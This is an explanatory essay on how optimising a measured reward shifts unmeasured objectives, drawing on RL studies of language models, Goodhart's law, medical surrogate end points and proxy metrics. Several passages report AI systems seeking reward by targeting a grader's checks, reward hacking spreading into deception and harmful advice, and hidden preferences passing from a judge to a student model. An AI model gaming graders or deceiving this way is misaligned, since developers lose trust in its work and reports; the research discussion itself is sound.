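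The researchers then repeated the experiment but trained every layer. The same text could now produce different feature scores before and after an update, which reintroduced the transmission term of the Price equation. Feature 27505 had one of the strongest positive correlations with reward, yet it fell over the first three updates in all three runs. In the first run, selection raised it by about 0.10, as expected, but the change in how the model represented the same answers lowered it by about 0.15. The average size of the transmission term was 55 per cent of the average observed change for the five features with positive correlations, and 2 per cent for the five with negative correlations.

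A fall like that of feature 27505 could mean that the model has less of whatever the feature detects, or that it now stores the same thing in a slightly different direction, which the old detector picks up less well. Soubki and colleagues point out that following the same trait through training may require refitting the detector at each stage.

A check of the first three updates with fresh samples showed that selection lowered all five control features in the first run, even though their starting correlations were practically zero. The largest fall was 0.14. Among the other ten features, the largest rise from selection was 0.43 and the largest fall was 0.83. So features with correlations near zero usually changed less, but they still changed. The other ten features came from the extremes of a pool of 32,768, so the direction of their change was the easiest to forecast.

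### Accounting and forecasting

The most impressive numbers in these experiments come from the Price equation. It is an identity that needs each answer's probability after the update, so these numbers are not forecasts, and the equation would fit equally well if reward correlations had nothing to do with the outcome. In the hint experiment, it gave final changes in sycophancy within 0.033 of the measured ones. For the ten correlated features in the first version of the feature experiment, calculated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, where a slope of 1 would be perfect agreement.

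The close fit does show that the accounting is practical. A language model has far too many possible answers to list, so Soubki and colleagues estimated the covariance from about a thousand sampled answers per update for each version of the hint prompts, and from 512 for the features. In the simulation, where they knew the true value, 64 samples per update were enough to reduce the final error to about 0.005. A developer could use the method on saved versions of a model to find which updates made it more sycophantic, and whether selection or transmission was responsible.

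A forecast has to work from what the designer knows before the update. Even under the exponential reweighting that the covariance rule assumes, the starting covariance is enough only for the first small step. Applying the same derivative as before to the covariance itself gives

d/dt Cov_t(M, V) = E_t[(M − E_t[M])² (V − E_t[V])].

The right-hand side is a third-order average because it multiplies three deviations. Its rate of change depends on a fourth-order average, and so on without end. Soubki and colleagues say that forecasting a whole training run requires a closure, an assumption that cuts off this chain. Bell curves provide one because their third-order average stays at zero. In the eight-patch example, the third-order average also starts at zero, but the higher-order terms still shrink the covariance as t grows.

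Such terms can matter more in longer runs. Each hint run used 12,800 training answers, and each feature run used 5,120. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week reinforcement-learning run with more than 100 million sampled answers, during which the model's abilities were still improving. A forecast that fails after five updates on school arithmetic is not much help in a run that long unless the designer keeps remeasuring the covariance.

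### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Some omitted objectives concern how a model reaches its answer. For example, a coding assistant might sometimes reason about what the grader will check and write code to satisfy those checks, and at other times try to solve the problem. Both approaches can produce the same patch, but a designer may care a lot about which one training makes more common.

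In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments (types of task, each with its grader), such as seeking reward.

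An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to show how variety could have this effect. Each answer either involves reasoning about reward (reward-seeking) or doesn't. Reward-seeking becomes more common when the answers that involve it score higher on average, as the covariance rule implies for any yes-or-no behaviour. If a tenth of answers involve reward-seeking and 60 per cent of them pass, compared with 40 per cent of the rest, the covariance between reward-seeking and passing is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018.

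The toy model then lets both approaches improve with practice, in proportion to how often the model uses them. The direct approach starts with nine times as much practice. If it overtakes reward-seeking before reward-seeking has spread, the covariance turns negative and reward-seeking dies out. In that case, the designer's starting value of 0.018 would have had the wrong sign for most of the run, because practice was changing the approaches while selection acted on them.

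Adding environments favours reward-seeking if skill at it transfers between environments better than task-specific skills do. Reward-seeking then benefits from practice in every environment, while each task-specific skill benefits mainly from practice in its own. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking came to dominate even when it was very rare at the start, provided there were enough environments. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments this took.

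One assumption the post states is that getting better at the direct approach does nothing for the reward-seeking one, which is unlikely for a language model that needs to write working code in either case. A commenter objected that the post's model ignores the training needed to acquire a skill. If reward-seeking depends on task skill anyway, it may be more effective to train the task skill alone. The prediction about variety therefore depends on how well each kind of skill transfers, which covariances from the base policy don't measure.

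### When the training text shows no trace of the trait

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where a trait changed even though it appeared in none of the sampled answers. Under the covariance rule, this can't happen. Their students were two small language models that wrote lists of invented words or of numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's base model, either given a prompt saying that it loved a particular animal, such as elephants, or trained further to prefer one. The judge's score for a list was the log-likelihood it assigned to that list. The rules of the task kept the animals' names out of the lists, and the student never saw anything the judge wrote.

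Kim and Choi paired every run with one whose judge preferred a different animal, and after 80 updates they compared the two students' own preferences. They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals. Two failed a check on the text. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference clearly moved towards its judge's animal, and in six of those 17 the text was only numbers. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the effect disappeared.

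The judges turned out to have slight biases about the text. In the word lists, they gave higher scores to strings that shared letters with the name of their animal, and in the number lists they favoured larger or smaller numbers. Such a bias can alter a preference about animals because the same parameters produce both. Let B be the student's preference for one animal's name over another's. In one update, the parameters move by a small step η times the sum, over the answers, of advantage times the gradient of log-probability. To first order, B therefore changes by

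ΔB ≈ η Σ A(c) k(c), where k(c) = ∇B · ∇log π(c).

The sum runs over the sampled lists c, and k(c) measures how much a list's probability rises when the parameters move in the direction that increases B. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so the sum is proportional to the covariance of A and k. This is still a covariance rule, but with k in place of V. A list's k can be positive even though the list contains only numbers and expresses no preference about elephants.

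Two judges with the same preference can therefore have different effects. Kim and Choi detected no transfer under judges from the other model family. Those judges did favour some lists over others because of their animal, but not the lists with a high k for this student.

Since k can be measured before training, the formula can be used to make a forecast. Kim and Choi correlated k with the difference between the two judges' scores on lists from the untrained student. The table gives their results for a Llama student that wrote invented words for judges with extra training.

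| Pair of animals | Correlation before training | Shift in relative likelihood after 80 updates | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant, tiger | 0.245 | 5.5% | no |
| Shrew, cuttlefish | 0.208 | 4.5% | yes |
| Jerboa, badger | 0.199 | 2.8% | no |
| Otter, beaver | 0.180 | 5.4% | yes |
| Warbler, slug | 0.140 | 11.6% | yes |
| Sloth, lemur | 0.064 | 17.8% | yes |

All six estimates have the sign that the correlation implies. However, stronger correlations mostly went with smaller shifts, and the largest shift was in the pair with the weakest correlation. Six pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but they are enough reason not to use the starting correlation to predict how far the preference will move.

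In some of the other combinations, even the sign was unstable because the correlation reversed as the student's policy changed. In another, the judges' initial scores differed between animals by no more than the usual noise between judges. A larger difference emerged only during training, but the preference still transferred. The formula also describes plain gradient steps, whereas the optimiser in these experiments rescales each parameter's step separately. Kim and Choi therefore treat their expression as a diagnosis of the first update.

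They were better at predicting a coarser outcome, whether any transfer would occur. The combinations with the weakest alignment showed no transfer, and those that did transfer started in the direction their alignment indicated. When the researchers replaced the animal lovers with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these dispositions appeared in the student's own answers, and measurements taken before training helped predict where.

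### Drift outside the training tasks

Developers usually worry about omitted objectives in settings that training never covered. A reward for passing tests applies only to coding prompts, and reweighting the answers to those prompts does not determine what the model will do when someone asks for medical advice.

Yet behaviour in such settings does change. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose work Soubki and colleagues cite, found that reward hacking (collecting reward through a flaw in the grader) can lead to broader misbehaviour outside the training task. Other researchers have found that models that learned to write insecure code went on to give harmful advice or behave deceptively.

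The same thing can happen in a welcome direction. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, compares two models that received the same amount of reinforcement learning. For one model, 5 per cent of that training used conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. That model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the decline was significant on three.

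Overlap between the training conversations and the evaluations might explain such a result, so in another run Jagadeesh and colleagues restricted the special 5 per cent to health conversations. The model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of reward hacking in code and of deception. When they instead excluded health and science from the training conversations, the model improved on nine of ten health evaluations.

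The simple covariance rule can't be applied to coding prompts in the health-only run, because Cov(M, V) has no value there. The added rewards scored only answers in health conversations, so answers to coding prompts had no such score that could covary with V. The version with k could in principle apply, since B can be any behaviour on any prompt, but someone would have to estimate k for each behaviour that might matter, and the result would cover only the first update. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest a cruder explanation, that training strengthens general traits which affect behaviour across many domains. In support, they report that among a range of OpenAI models, those that did well on one alignment evaluation tended to do slightly better on others. However, the average rank correlation was only about 0.11, and it compares different models, not different answers from one model.

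How far the effect extends to other models is unclear. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with 100 GRPO updates, but found much weaker effects on the other models they tried. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. The second explanation would fit the covariance rule, under which a trait moves slowly once nearly all answers show it. When 95 per cent of answers show the trait, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.0475, less than a fifth of its value at 50 per cent, so the same gap in reward would initially move the trait less than a fifth as fast.

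## Which correlation predicts the direction, and which ones mislead?

Suppose the number of tests a patch passes has a correlation of 0.5 with its maintainability across the assistant's patches. Passing tests may make code easier to maintain, tidy code may pass more tests, or something else, such as an easy request, may help with both. The designer needs to know which explanation is true if training changes how the assistant writes patches, but not if they only select among existing patches. The correlation can also change sign depending on whether the designer compares patches for one request, patches for many requests or whole training runs.

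### Three causal structures behind one correlation

Let M and V be bell-curve scores with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5.

If M causes V, then V = 0.5M + e, where e is everything else that affects V. Raising M by 1 then raises V by 0.5. For example, a patch that passes its tests may need fewer workarounds later and so be easier to maintain.

If V causes M, perhaps because bugs are easier to spot in tidy code, then M = 0.5V + e. Training that repairs specific failures raises e, which raises M without changing V. Training that raises M only by making code tidier has to raise V by two units for each unit of M.

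If a common cause C, such as the model's general skill as a programmer, affects both M and V, then M = 0.71C + e₁ and V = 0.71C + e₂. Repairing specific failures again raises M alone, but training that raises M by 1 through C also raises V by 1.

The table gives the change in average V when average M rises by 1.

| Causal structure | Selection of existing high-M patches | Change to M alone | Change to whatever causes M |
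|---|---|---|---|
| M causes V | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| V causes M | +0.5 | 0 | +2 |
| C causes both | +0.5 | 0 | +1 |

The designer can't tell these structures apart by scoring more patches from the base policy, but an experiment can help. The designer could repair a random half of the failing patches until they pass, then ask reviewers to score both halves for maintainability. If the repaired half scores no higher, that kind of repair doesn't improve V, however strong the original correlation was.

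*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes the same distinction between selection and intervention, and lists ways an intervention can break the link between a metric and a goal. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the metric without affecting learning. Someone can also intervene on a step between the goal and the metric. If tidiness prevents bugs, the assistant does this when it fixes the bugs directly.

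Their remaining case is an intervention on a shared cause. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, students may do better on two correlated tests, but the correlation between the tests will probably fall because the students differ less in those skills. In the coding example, if training gave every patch the same high C, the covariance of M and V would drop from 0.5 to zero. V would have improved, but further selection on M would not improve it any more.

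### Correlations between prompts and within them

The request is a common cause that training cannot change. Suppose users send two requests equally often, and the assistant has two equally likely answers to each.

| Request | Answer | M | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Easy | B | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Hard | C | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Hard | D | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For each request, the answer that passes more tests is harder to maintain, and the slope of V on M is exactly −1. Across all four answers, however, the covariance is 0.11 and the variance of M is 0.17, so the slope is 0.65. The correlation is 0.84, which would look very reassuring. The pooled covariance is positive because differences between the requests contribute +0.12, while differences between answers to the same request contribute −0.01.

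Training can make B more likely than A, and D more likely than C. It can't make B more likely by making D less likely, because the probabilities of the answers to each request must add up to one and users decide which requests to send. If the assistant always gives B and D after training, average M rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and average V falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The pooled slope would have predicted a rise in V of about 0.065. GRPO explicitly compares answers to the same request by subtracting their average score from each answer's score.

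Economists make the same adjustment with a fixed-effects regression, which gives every group its own intercept. This is equivalent to subtracting each group's averages from its members' scores before fitting the line. Cochran's formula shows how much difference it makes here. Let D be 1 for the easy request and 0 for the hard one. The regression that includes D is

V = 0.3 − M + 1.4D,

and the slope from regressing D on M is 0.2/0.17, or 1.18. Leaving out the request therefore adds 1.4 × 1.18 = 1.65 to the slope on M, which turns −1 into 0.65. The pooled estimate of δ has an omitted-variable bias of its own.

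The pooled slope does predict what happens when the designer filters answers across all requests. If the designer keeps only answers with M of at least 0.8, A and B remain, and average V rises to 0.8. The whole gain comes from discarding the hard request. It is real if the product can decline hard requests, but it disappears if the assistant has to answer them.

Even the within-request slope is an average over requests, and individual requests may have slopes of the opposite sign. Because a language model uses the same parameters for every request, training on one request can change its behaviour on another, as the hint experiment showed. The slope's sign for a single request therefore may not determine which way the unmeasured objective moves, even on that request.

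Online experimenters have found similar differences between groups of users. In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) warns that an overall correlation between a proxy and an outcome can hide segments of users where the proxy points the wrong way. On two public datasets, the segment-level fragility rate was 68 per cent for recommendations and 13 per cent for advertising. Yet the proxy gave the right overall direction more than 96 per cent of the time in both, so disagreement within segments need not reverse the overall direction.

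### Health cost in place of health need

A correlation can have the right sign and still mislead about who benefits. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used each patient's predicted future health costs as a stand-in for health need. Sicker patients usually cost more, so choosing people with high predicted costs selects people who are sicker than average.

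But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients, partly because of unequal access to care. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically qualified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

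The algorithm only sorted existing patients, and the covariance rule would correctly predict that average need rises among those it selected. However, a single line that predicts need from cost underestimates need for Black patients and overestimates it for White patients. The line's errors are uncorrelated with cost across all patients but correlated with race. A designer who cares about how help is distributed has another omitted objective, which the covariance between cost and average need does not describe.

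### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers face a version of the designer's problem when they test a treatment. Deaths may take years to accumulate, so researchers often measure a surrogate end point, such as blood pressure or tumour size, instead of the outcome patients care about.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, show that a treatment can make the true end point worse even when it improves the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true end point. They call this the surrogate paradox, and show that it can occur even with surrogates that meet several formal criteria from earlier work. The signs of these two effects therefore don't determine the sign of the treatment's total effect on the true end point.

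Tyler VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates*, traces the paradox to three possible sources. One is a direct effect that bypasses the surrogate. Suppose training raises test passing, M, by 1, and each unit of M raises maintainability, V, by 0.5. The same training teaches the assistant to leave out comments, which lowers V by 0.8. Maintainability then falls by 0.3, even though passing tests helps it.

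Confounding can also make a surrogate look helpful when it isn't. In the four answers above, for example, request difficulty created a positive pooled correlation between two objectives that conflicted on every request.

The paradox can arise without either problem if the treatment improves the surrogate in the wrong cases. Suppose half of all requests are for short scripts and half are for large programs, and training has no effect on V except through M:

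| Kind of request | Effect of training on M | Effect on V of one unit of M | Effect of training on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short scripts | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Large programs | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Average | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

On average, training raises M and M raises V, yet training lowers V. Multiplying the two average effects would predict a gain of 0.5 in V. This is wrong because all the improvement in M happens on short scripts, where raising M lowers V. So even a randomised experiment that correctly measured the average effect of M on V could lead us to predict the wrong sign for training's effect on V. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, attribute the paradox to unobserved confounders. The kind of request would be such a confounder here if nobody had recorded it.

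### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were at greater risk of sudden death if they had frequent extra heartbeats (ventricular premature depolarisations). Some drugs could suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether doing so would save lives.

Patients were eligible if they had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Encainide, flecainide or moricizine suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989. The investigators then randomly assigned these 1,727 patients to an active drug or a placebo, so the comparison included only patients in whom a drug could improve the surrogate.

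The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up, during which 56 of 730 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, but there were 33 of these events in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on either drug (8.3 per cent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).

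The trial itself shows the difference between selection and intervention. Across CAST and its successor, CAST-II, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41 per cent lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than those whose beats were hard to suppress. A doctor who selected the first group would have chosen patients with better prospects. But giving them encainide or flecainide more than doubled their risk of death.

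The deaths show that the drugs did harm, but not whether suppressing extra beats was itself helpful or harmful. No group in CAST had its extra beats suppressed without a drug, so the trial couldn't test whether suppression is beneficial, as a surrogate paradox in the strict sense requires. Damaged heart muscle might cause both the extra beats and sudden death, in which case suppressing the beats wouldn't prevent deaths and any direct harm from the drugs would increase them.

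Trial results also may not apply to patients unlike those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accepts the warning against flecainide for the kind of patients CAST enrolled, but argues that doctors went too far when they extended the finding to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

### Comparing patients and comparing trials

One way to guard against this kind of failure is to check across many treatments whether those that improved the surrogate more also improved the final outcome more. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, call this trial-level surrogacy and distinguish it from individual-level surrogacy, in which patients with a better surrogate result tend to have a better final outcome.

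Buyse and colleagues give two examples from breast cancer. In the first, the surrogate is pathological complete response, meaning doctors find no remaining invasive cancer after drug treatment and surgery. In the second, the surrogate is disease-free survival, which stands in for overall survival among patients with HER2-positive cancer. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the final outcome that is explained by treatment effects on the surrogate.

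| Surrogate | Final outcome | Link between patients | Trial-level R² | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response | Event-free survival | Hazard ratio of 0.44 | 0.03 | 12 |
| Disease-free survival | Overall survival | Correlation of 0.90 | 0.85 | 8 |

A hazard ratio of 0.44 means that patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse and other adverse events. Yet how much a treatment increased complete responses barely predicted how much it improved event-free survival. The estimate of this relationship across trials rests on only 12 trials of quite different treatments, and its confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.25. Still, both surrogates looked strong in comparisons between patients, and only comparing the trials revealed the difference between them.

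Buyse and colleagues explain such gaps partly by direct effects and confounding, but they add a mechanism missing from the causal structures above. Doctors may treat patients more aggressively when their surrogate result is poor. If this extra treatment works, a drug that produces fewer complete responses can end up with the same survival rate as a better one. Similarly, if engineers carefully rewrote every patch from the coding assistant that failed its tests, those patches could end up tidier, and M would become a worse guide to the maintainability of the code the company keeps.

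A trial-level relationship can also weaken as circumstances change. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level R² between progression-free survival and overall survival was 0.98 across ten trials from a period when later treatment options were limited. In a more recent analysis of 22 trials, it was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing number of effective treatments available after the cancer progresses may have weakened the link.

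### Proxy metrics in online experiments

Online companies can learn from far more experiments than cancer researchers can. In an A/B test, a company shows a changed version of its product to one random group of users and the existing version to another. The average difference between the groups estimates the treatment effect. The company may care most about long-term retention or revenue, often called the north star, but a short test seldom measures effects on it precisely, so the company uses a faster proxy, such as clicks or viewing time.

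Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, explain why a correlation across users can mislead. People who click more may also buy more, so clicks and purchases correlate positively. But making headlines more like clickbait can increase clicks and reduce purchases. If most experiments involve this trade-off, the correlation between treatment effects on clicks and purchases is negative.

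The company needs the correlation across treatments, because when it launches the treatments that raise clicks most, it selects among treatments, not users. Let V be a treatment's true effect on purchases and M its true effect on clicks. By the covariance rule, the average V of the launched treatments depends on how V and M vary together from one treatment to another.

Measuring that covariance is harder than it sounds, because the company sees only estimates. It calculates a treatment's effects on clicks and purchases from the same users. If one group happens to include more enthusiastic users, it will have more clicks and more purchases even if the treatment does nothing. With n users in each group,

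covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + 2ω/n,

where ω is the covariance between the two metrics across users.

Suppose both metrics have a variance of 1, ω is 0.5, and the covariance of the true effects is −0.0001. The extra term is then 1/n:

| Users per group | Extra term | Covariance of estimated effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +0.0005 | +0.0004 |
| 10,000 | +0.0001 | 0 |
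| 100,000 | +0.00001 | −0.00009 |

With 2,000 users per group, the company would find a positive relationship and conclude that clickbait helps sales. Running more experiments of that size would only make it more confident in the wrong sign. It needs larger experiments or a way to remove the extra term. One method Bibaut and colleagues propose is to estimate ω from a large number of users and subtract the term.

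They tested this method on 96 comparisons from Netflix. The slope between the estimated effects on a short-term metric and a long-term one was about 50 per cent steeper when each experiment was cut to one million users than with 15 million. Subtracting the shared noise reduced the median error in the covariance by about 63 per cent. They measured that error against the corrected estimate from the full experiments, so the test shows that the method works on smaller samples but does not show that the full-sample estimate was right.

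A reward designer could treat past training runs as experiments, measuring how much each run changed tests passed and maintainability. Scoring both on the same sampled patches would introduce the same shared noise. The designer could avoid this by measuring the change in M on one half of the patches and the change in V on the other, so that a lucky sample of tidy, working patches can't affect both. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) uses this approach with customers of the online retailer Zalando, across 262 experiments and 69 possible proxies.

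The results suggest that removing the noise is not always better. Proxies that correlated more strongly with the north star among customers also tended to have treatment effects that agreed more closely with those on the north star, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Among the 14 basic metrics, which avoid the overlap between composite proxies, the rank correlation was 0.50 and its confidence interval included zero. In simulations based on the Zalando data, ranking proxies by the uncorrected correlation put a random pair in the right order 82 per cent of the time. A method that removed all the shared noise was right only 64 per cent of the time, even when it was given the exact amount to subtract.

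Correctly subtracting shared noise can make a ranking of proxies worse. Suppose two proxies have true effects whose covariances with the north star are 1.0 and 0.8, and the shared noise adds 1.0 to the first and 0.4 to the second. The company would expect to see 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise reduces the gap between them from 0.8 to 0.2, but the uncertainty from the limited number of experiments stays the same. As Provenzano points out, the company would then need 16 times as many experiments to rank the proxies equally reliably.

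This finding concerns which proxy is better, not whether a given proxy will push the north star up or down. In the clickbait example, the noise favours the wrong answer and must be removed. A designer with only a few training runs would also struggle to estimate the covariance of the runs' effects. A few of Zalando's 262 experiments carried so much weight that, for the typical proxy, the full set was equivalent to only about ten equally informative experiments.

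Sometimes the omitted objective can be measured, but only noisily, as maintainability would be if reviewers scored a small sample of patches. For a noisy objective, or north star, Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes judging each experiment on a weighted average of its estimated effects on the proxy and the north star. The proxy gets more weight when its true effects have tracked the north star's in past experiments, and less as the current experiment includes more users. In Chou's main simulated setting, where the true effects have a correlation of 0.8, the approximate formula gives the proxy 93 per cent of the weight with 1,000 users per group and 11 per cent with 20,000. The proxy's true effects vary ten times as much as the north star's there, so even at 11 per cent the proxy has about as much influence on the decision as the north star.

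## What happens when the two objectives compete for effort or resources?

Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores say that teachers will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Supporters expect the same pay to make teachers work harder and take more interest in their students. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a model that covers both possibilities. In the model, the outcome depends on whether work on one task makes work on the other harder or easier, not on whether teachers who are good at drilling also tend to be inspiring.

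### The multitask model

An agent, such as a teacher, puts effort e₁ into one task and e₂ into another, at a personal cost of C(e₁, e₂). The principal, here the school, pays α₁ for each unit of e₁ and α₂ for each unit of e₂. The school may measure effort with some random error, but in this model the error doesn't affect the agent's choice, which maximises

α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ − C(e₁, e₂).

At the best choice, the cost of a little more effort on each task equals the pay for it. That is, C₁ = α₁ and C₂ = α₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the derivatives of the cost with respect to effort on each task.

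Now suppose that nobody can measure task 2, so α₂ is zero. The agent may still do some of it, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point. If the school raises α₁ slightly, both conditions must keep holding:

C₁₁ de₁ + C₁₂ de₂ = dα₁

C₁₂ de₁ + C₂₂ de₂ = 0.

The second equation gives de₂ = −(C₁₂/C₂₂) de₁. Putting this into the first gives

de₁/dα₁ = C₂₂/D and de₂/dα₁ = −C₁₂/D, where D = C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂².

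If costs curve upwards in every direction, C₂₂ and D are both positive, so paying for task 1 raises effort on task 1. The effect on task 2 depends on the sign of the cross-partial derivative C₁₂, which is the amount by which an extra unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, perhaps because the teacher has only so many hours, the tasks are substitutes and e₂ falls. If it is negative, perhaps because preparing one kind of lesson makes the other easier, the tasks are complements and e₂ rises.

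If e₁ is the measured reward and e₂ is the omitted objective, e₂ drifts by −C₁₂/C₂₂ per unit of e₁. This expression does not contain the auxiliary slope δ.

The same ratio affects how much the school should pay. If a unit of task 1 is worth B₁, a unit of task 2 is worth B₂ and the agent doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate is α₁ = B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. For substitutes, this rate falls as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable, and it can turn negative.

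Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that are perfect substitutes, meaning that the agent cares only about total effort. Any bonus for task 1 then drives effort on task 2 to zero. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can check the completion date but not the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without any attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed fee. Bonuses for timely completion are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can specify and monitor its quality.

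### A perfect correlation with the wrong sign

Suppose the cost of effort is

C = ½(e₁² + e₂²) + 0.5e₁e₂ − a(e₁ + e₂),

where a is the agent's ability, which makes both tasks easier. The cross-partial is 0.5, so the tasks are substitutes. The agent's two conditions are

e₁ + 0.5e₂ = a + α₁ and e₂ + 0.5e₁ = a,

and their solution is

e₁ = (2/3)a + (4/3)α₁ and e₂ = (2/3)a − (2/3)α₁.

Without pay, every agent puts the same effort into both tasks, and abler agents do more of each, so the correlation between the two efforts across agents is exactly 1, and δ is also 1. But each unit of pay on task 1 raises e₁ by 1.33 and lowers e₂ by 0.67. The table shows three agents before and after the principal introduces a pay rate of 0.75 on task 1.

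| Ability | e₁ unpaid | e₂ unpaid | e₁ paid | e₂ paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |

A principal who relied on δ would expect e₂ to rise by 1 along with e₁, but e₂ falls by 0.5. The true objective, e₁ + γe₂, therefore rises by 0.5 instead of the forecast 2 when γ = 1, and it falls when γ is above 2. The same δ would have correctly predicted the effect of selective hiring, since keeping only the ablest unpaid agent raises average e₁ and average e₂ each from 2 to 3.

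Measuring the correlation again after the change doesn't help. Among the paid agents it is still exactly 1, with a slope of 1, because everyone's e₂ fell by the same amount. The principal would have to compare the same agents before and after, or pay different agents different rates. If rates vary independently of ability, the covariance across agents is

(4Var(a) − 8Var(α₁))/9,

which turns negative once the variance of pay exceeds half the variance of ability.

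The error can also go the other way. The tasks become complements if the +0.5 in the cost is changed to −0.5. If the agents also differ only in taste, and those who like task 1 more like task 2 correspondingly less, their unpaid efforts on the two tasks have a correlation of −1. But paying any agent for task 1 raises that agent's effort on both tasks.

Hiring can also offset the harm from a bonus. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) shows that firms do best to hire managers who favour what the firm measures poorly, since the firm can then pay strongly for the rest. Such a preference works like pay for task 2. In the example with substitutes, an agent who values each unit of e₂ at 0.5 and receives a rate of 1 for task 1 raises e₁ by 1 and leaves e₂ unchanged. Chaigneau suggests this is why some firms with environmental and social commitments hire chief executives who share them but tie little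 of their pay to them. A coding assistant that already favoured tidy code might be protected in the same way at first, but reinforcement learning could also weaken that preference, whereas the firms in Chaigneau's paper rely on their managers keeping theirs.

### A covariance that gives the right sign

The multitask model and the covariance rule agree if the covariance is taken from the day-to-day variation in a single unpaid agent's efforts, where each combination of efforts has a probability proportional to exp(−C/T). Combinations with a high C are then rare, and T sets how much the efforts vary. With the cost function above, the efforts are normally distributed, each with a variance of 1.33T, and their covariance is −0.67T.

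If pay changes the agent's net cost from C to C − α₁e₁, each probability is multiplied by exp(α₁e₁/T) and rescaled. The covariance rule follows from this exponential reweighting, which has strength α₁/T. Under the rule, average e₁ changes by 1.33α₁ and average e₂ by −0.67α₁, which are exactly the effort responses. Ability misled the principal just as the difficulty of requests misled the designer of the coding assistant, because it created a positive covariance between cases, and pay could not change it.

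Comparing an agent only with itself doesn't always reveal the trade-off between objectives, though. In this example, we assumed that day-to-day variation reflects that trade-off. But a teacher who sleeps badly may do both tasks worse the next day, which produces a positive covariance even within one teacher. Likewise, some of the assistant's answers to a request may be more careful in every respect than others. If the assistant rarely works at the limit of its ability, its answers may contain little evidence of the trade-off it would face there.

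### Baker's measure of alignment

The economist George Baker proposed a way to judge a performance measure by the effort it brings about. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets it out for two tasks. The true objective and the measured reward are

U = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + noise and M = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + noise,

and the cost of effort is ½(e₁² + e₂²), with no interaction between tasks. An agent who earns α per unit of M and doesn't mind risk chooses e₁ = αg₁ and e₂ = αg₂. The rate that produces the most value, net of the cost of effort, is

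α = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²) = (|f|/|g|) cos θ.

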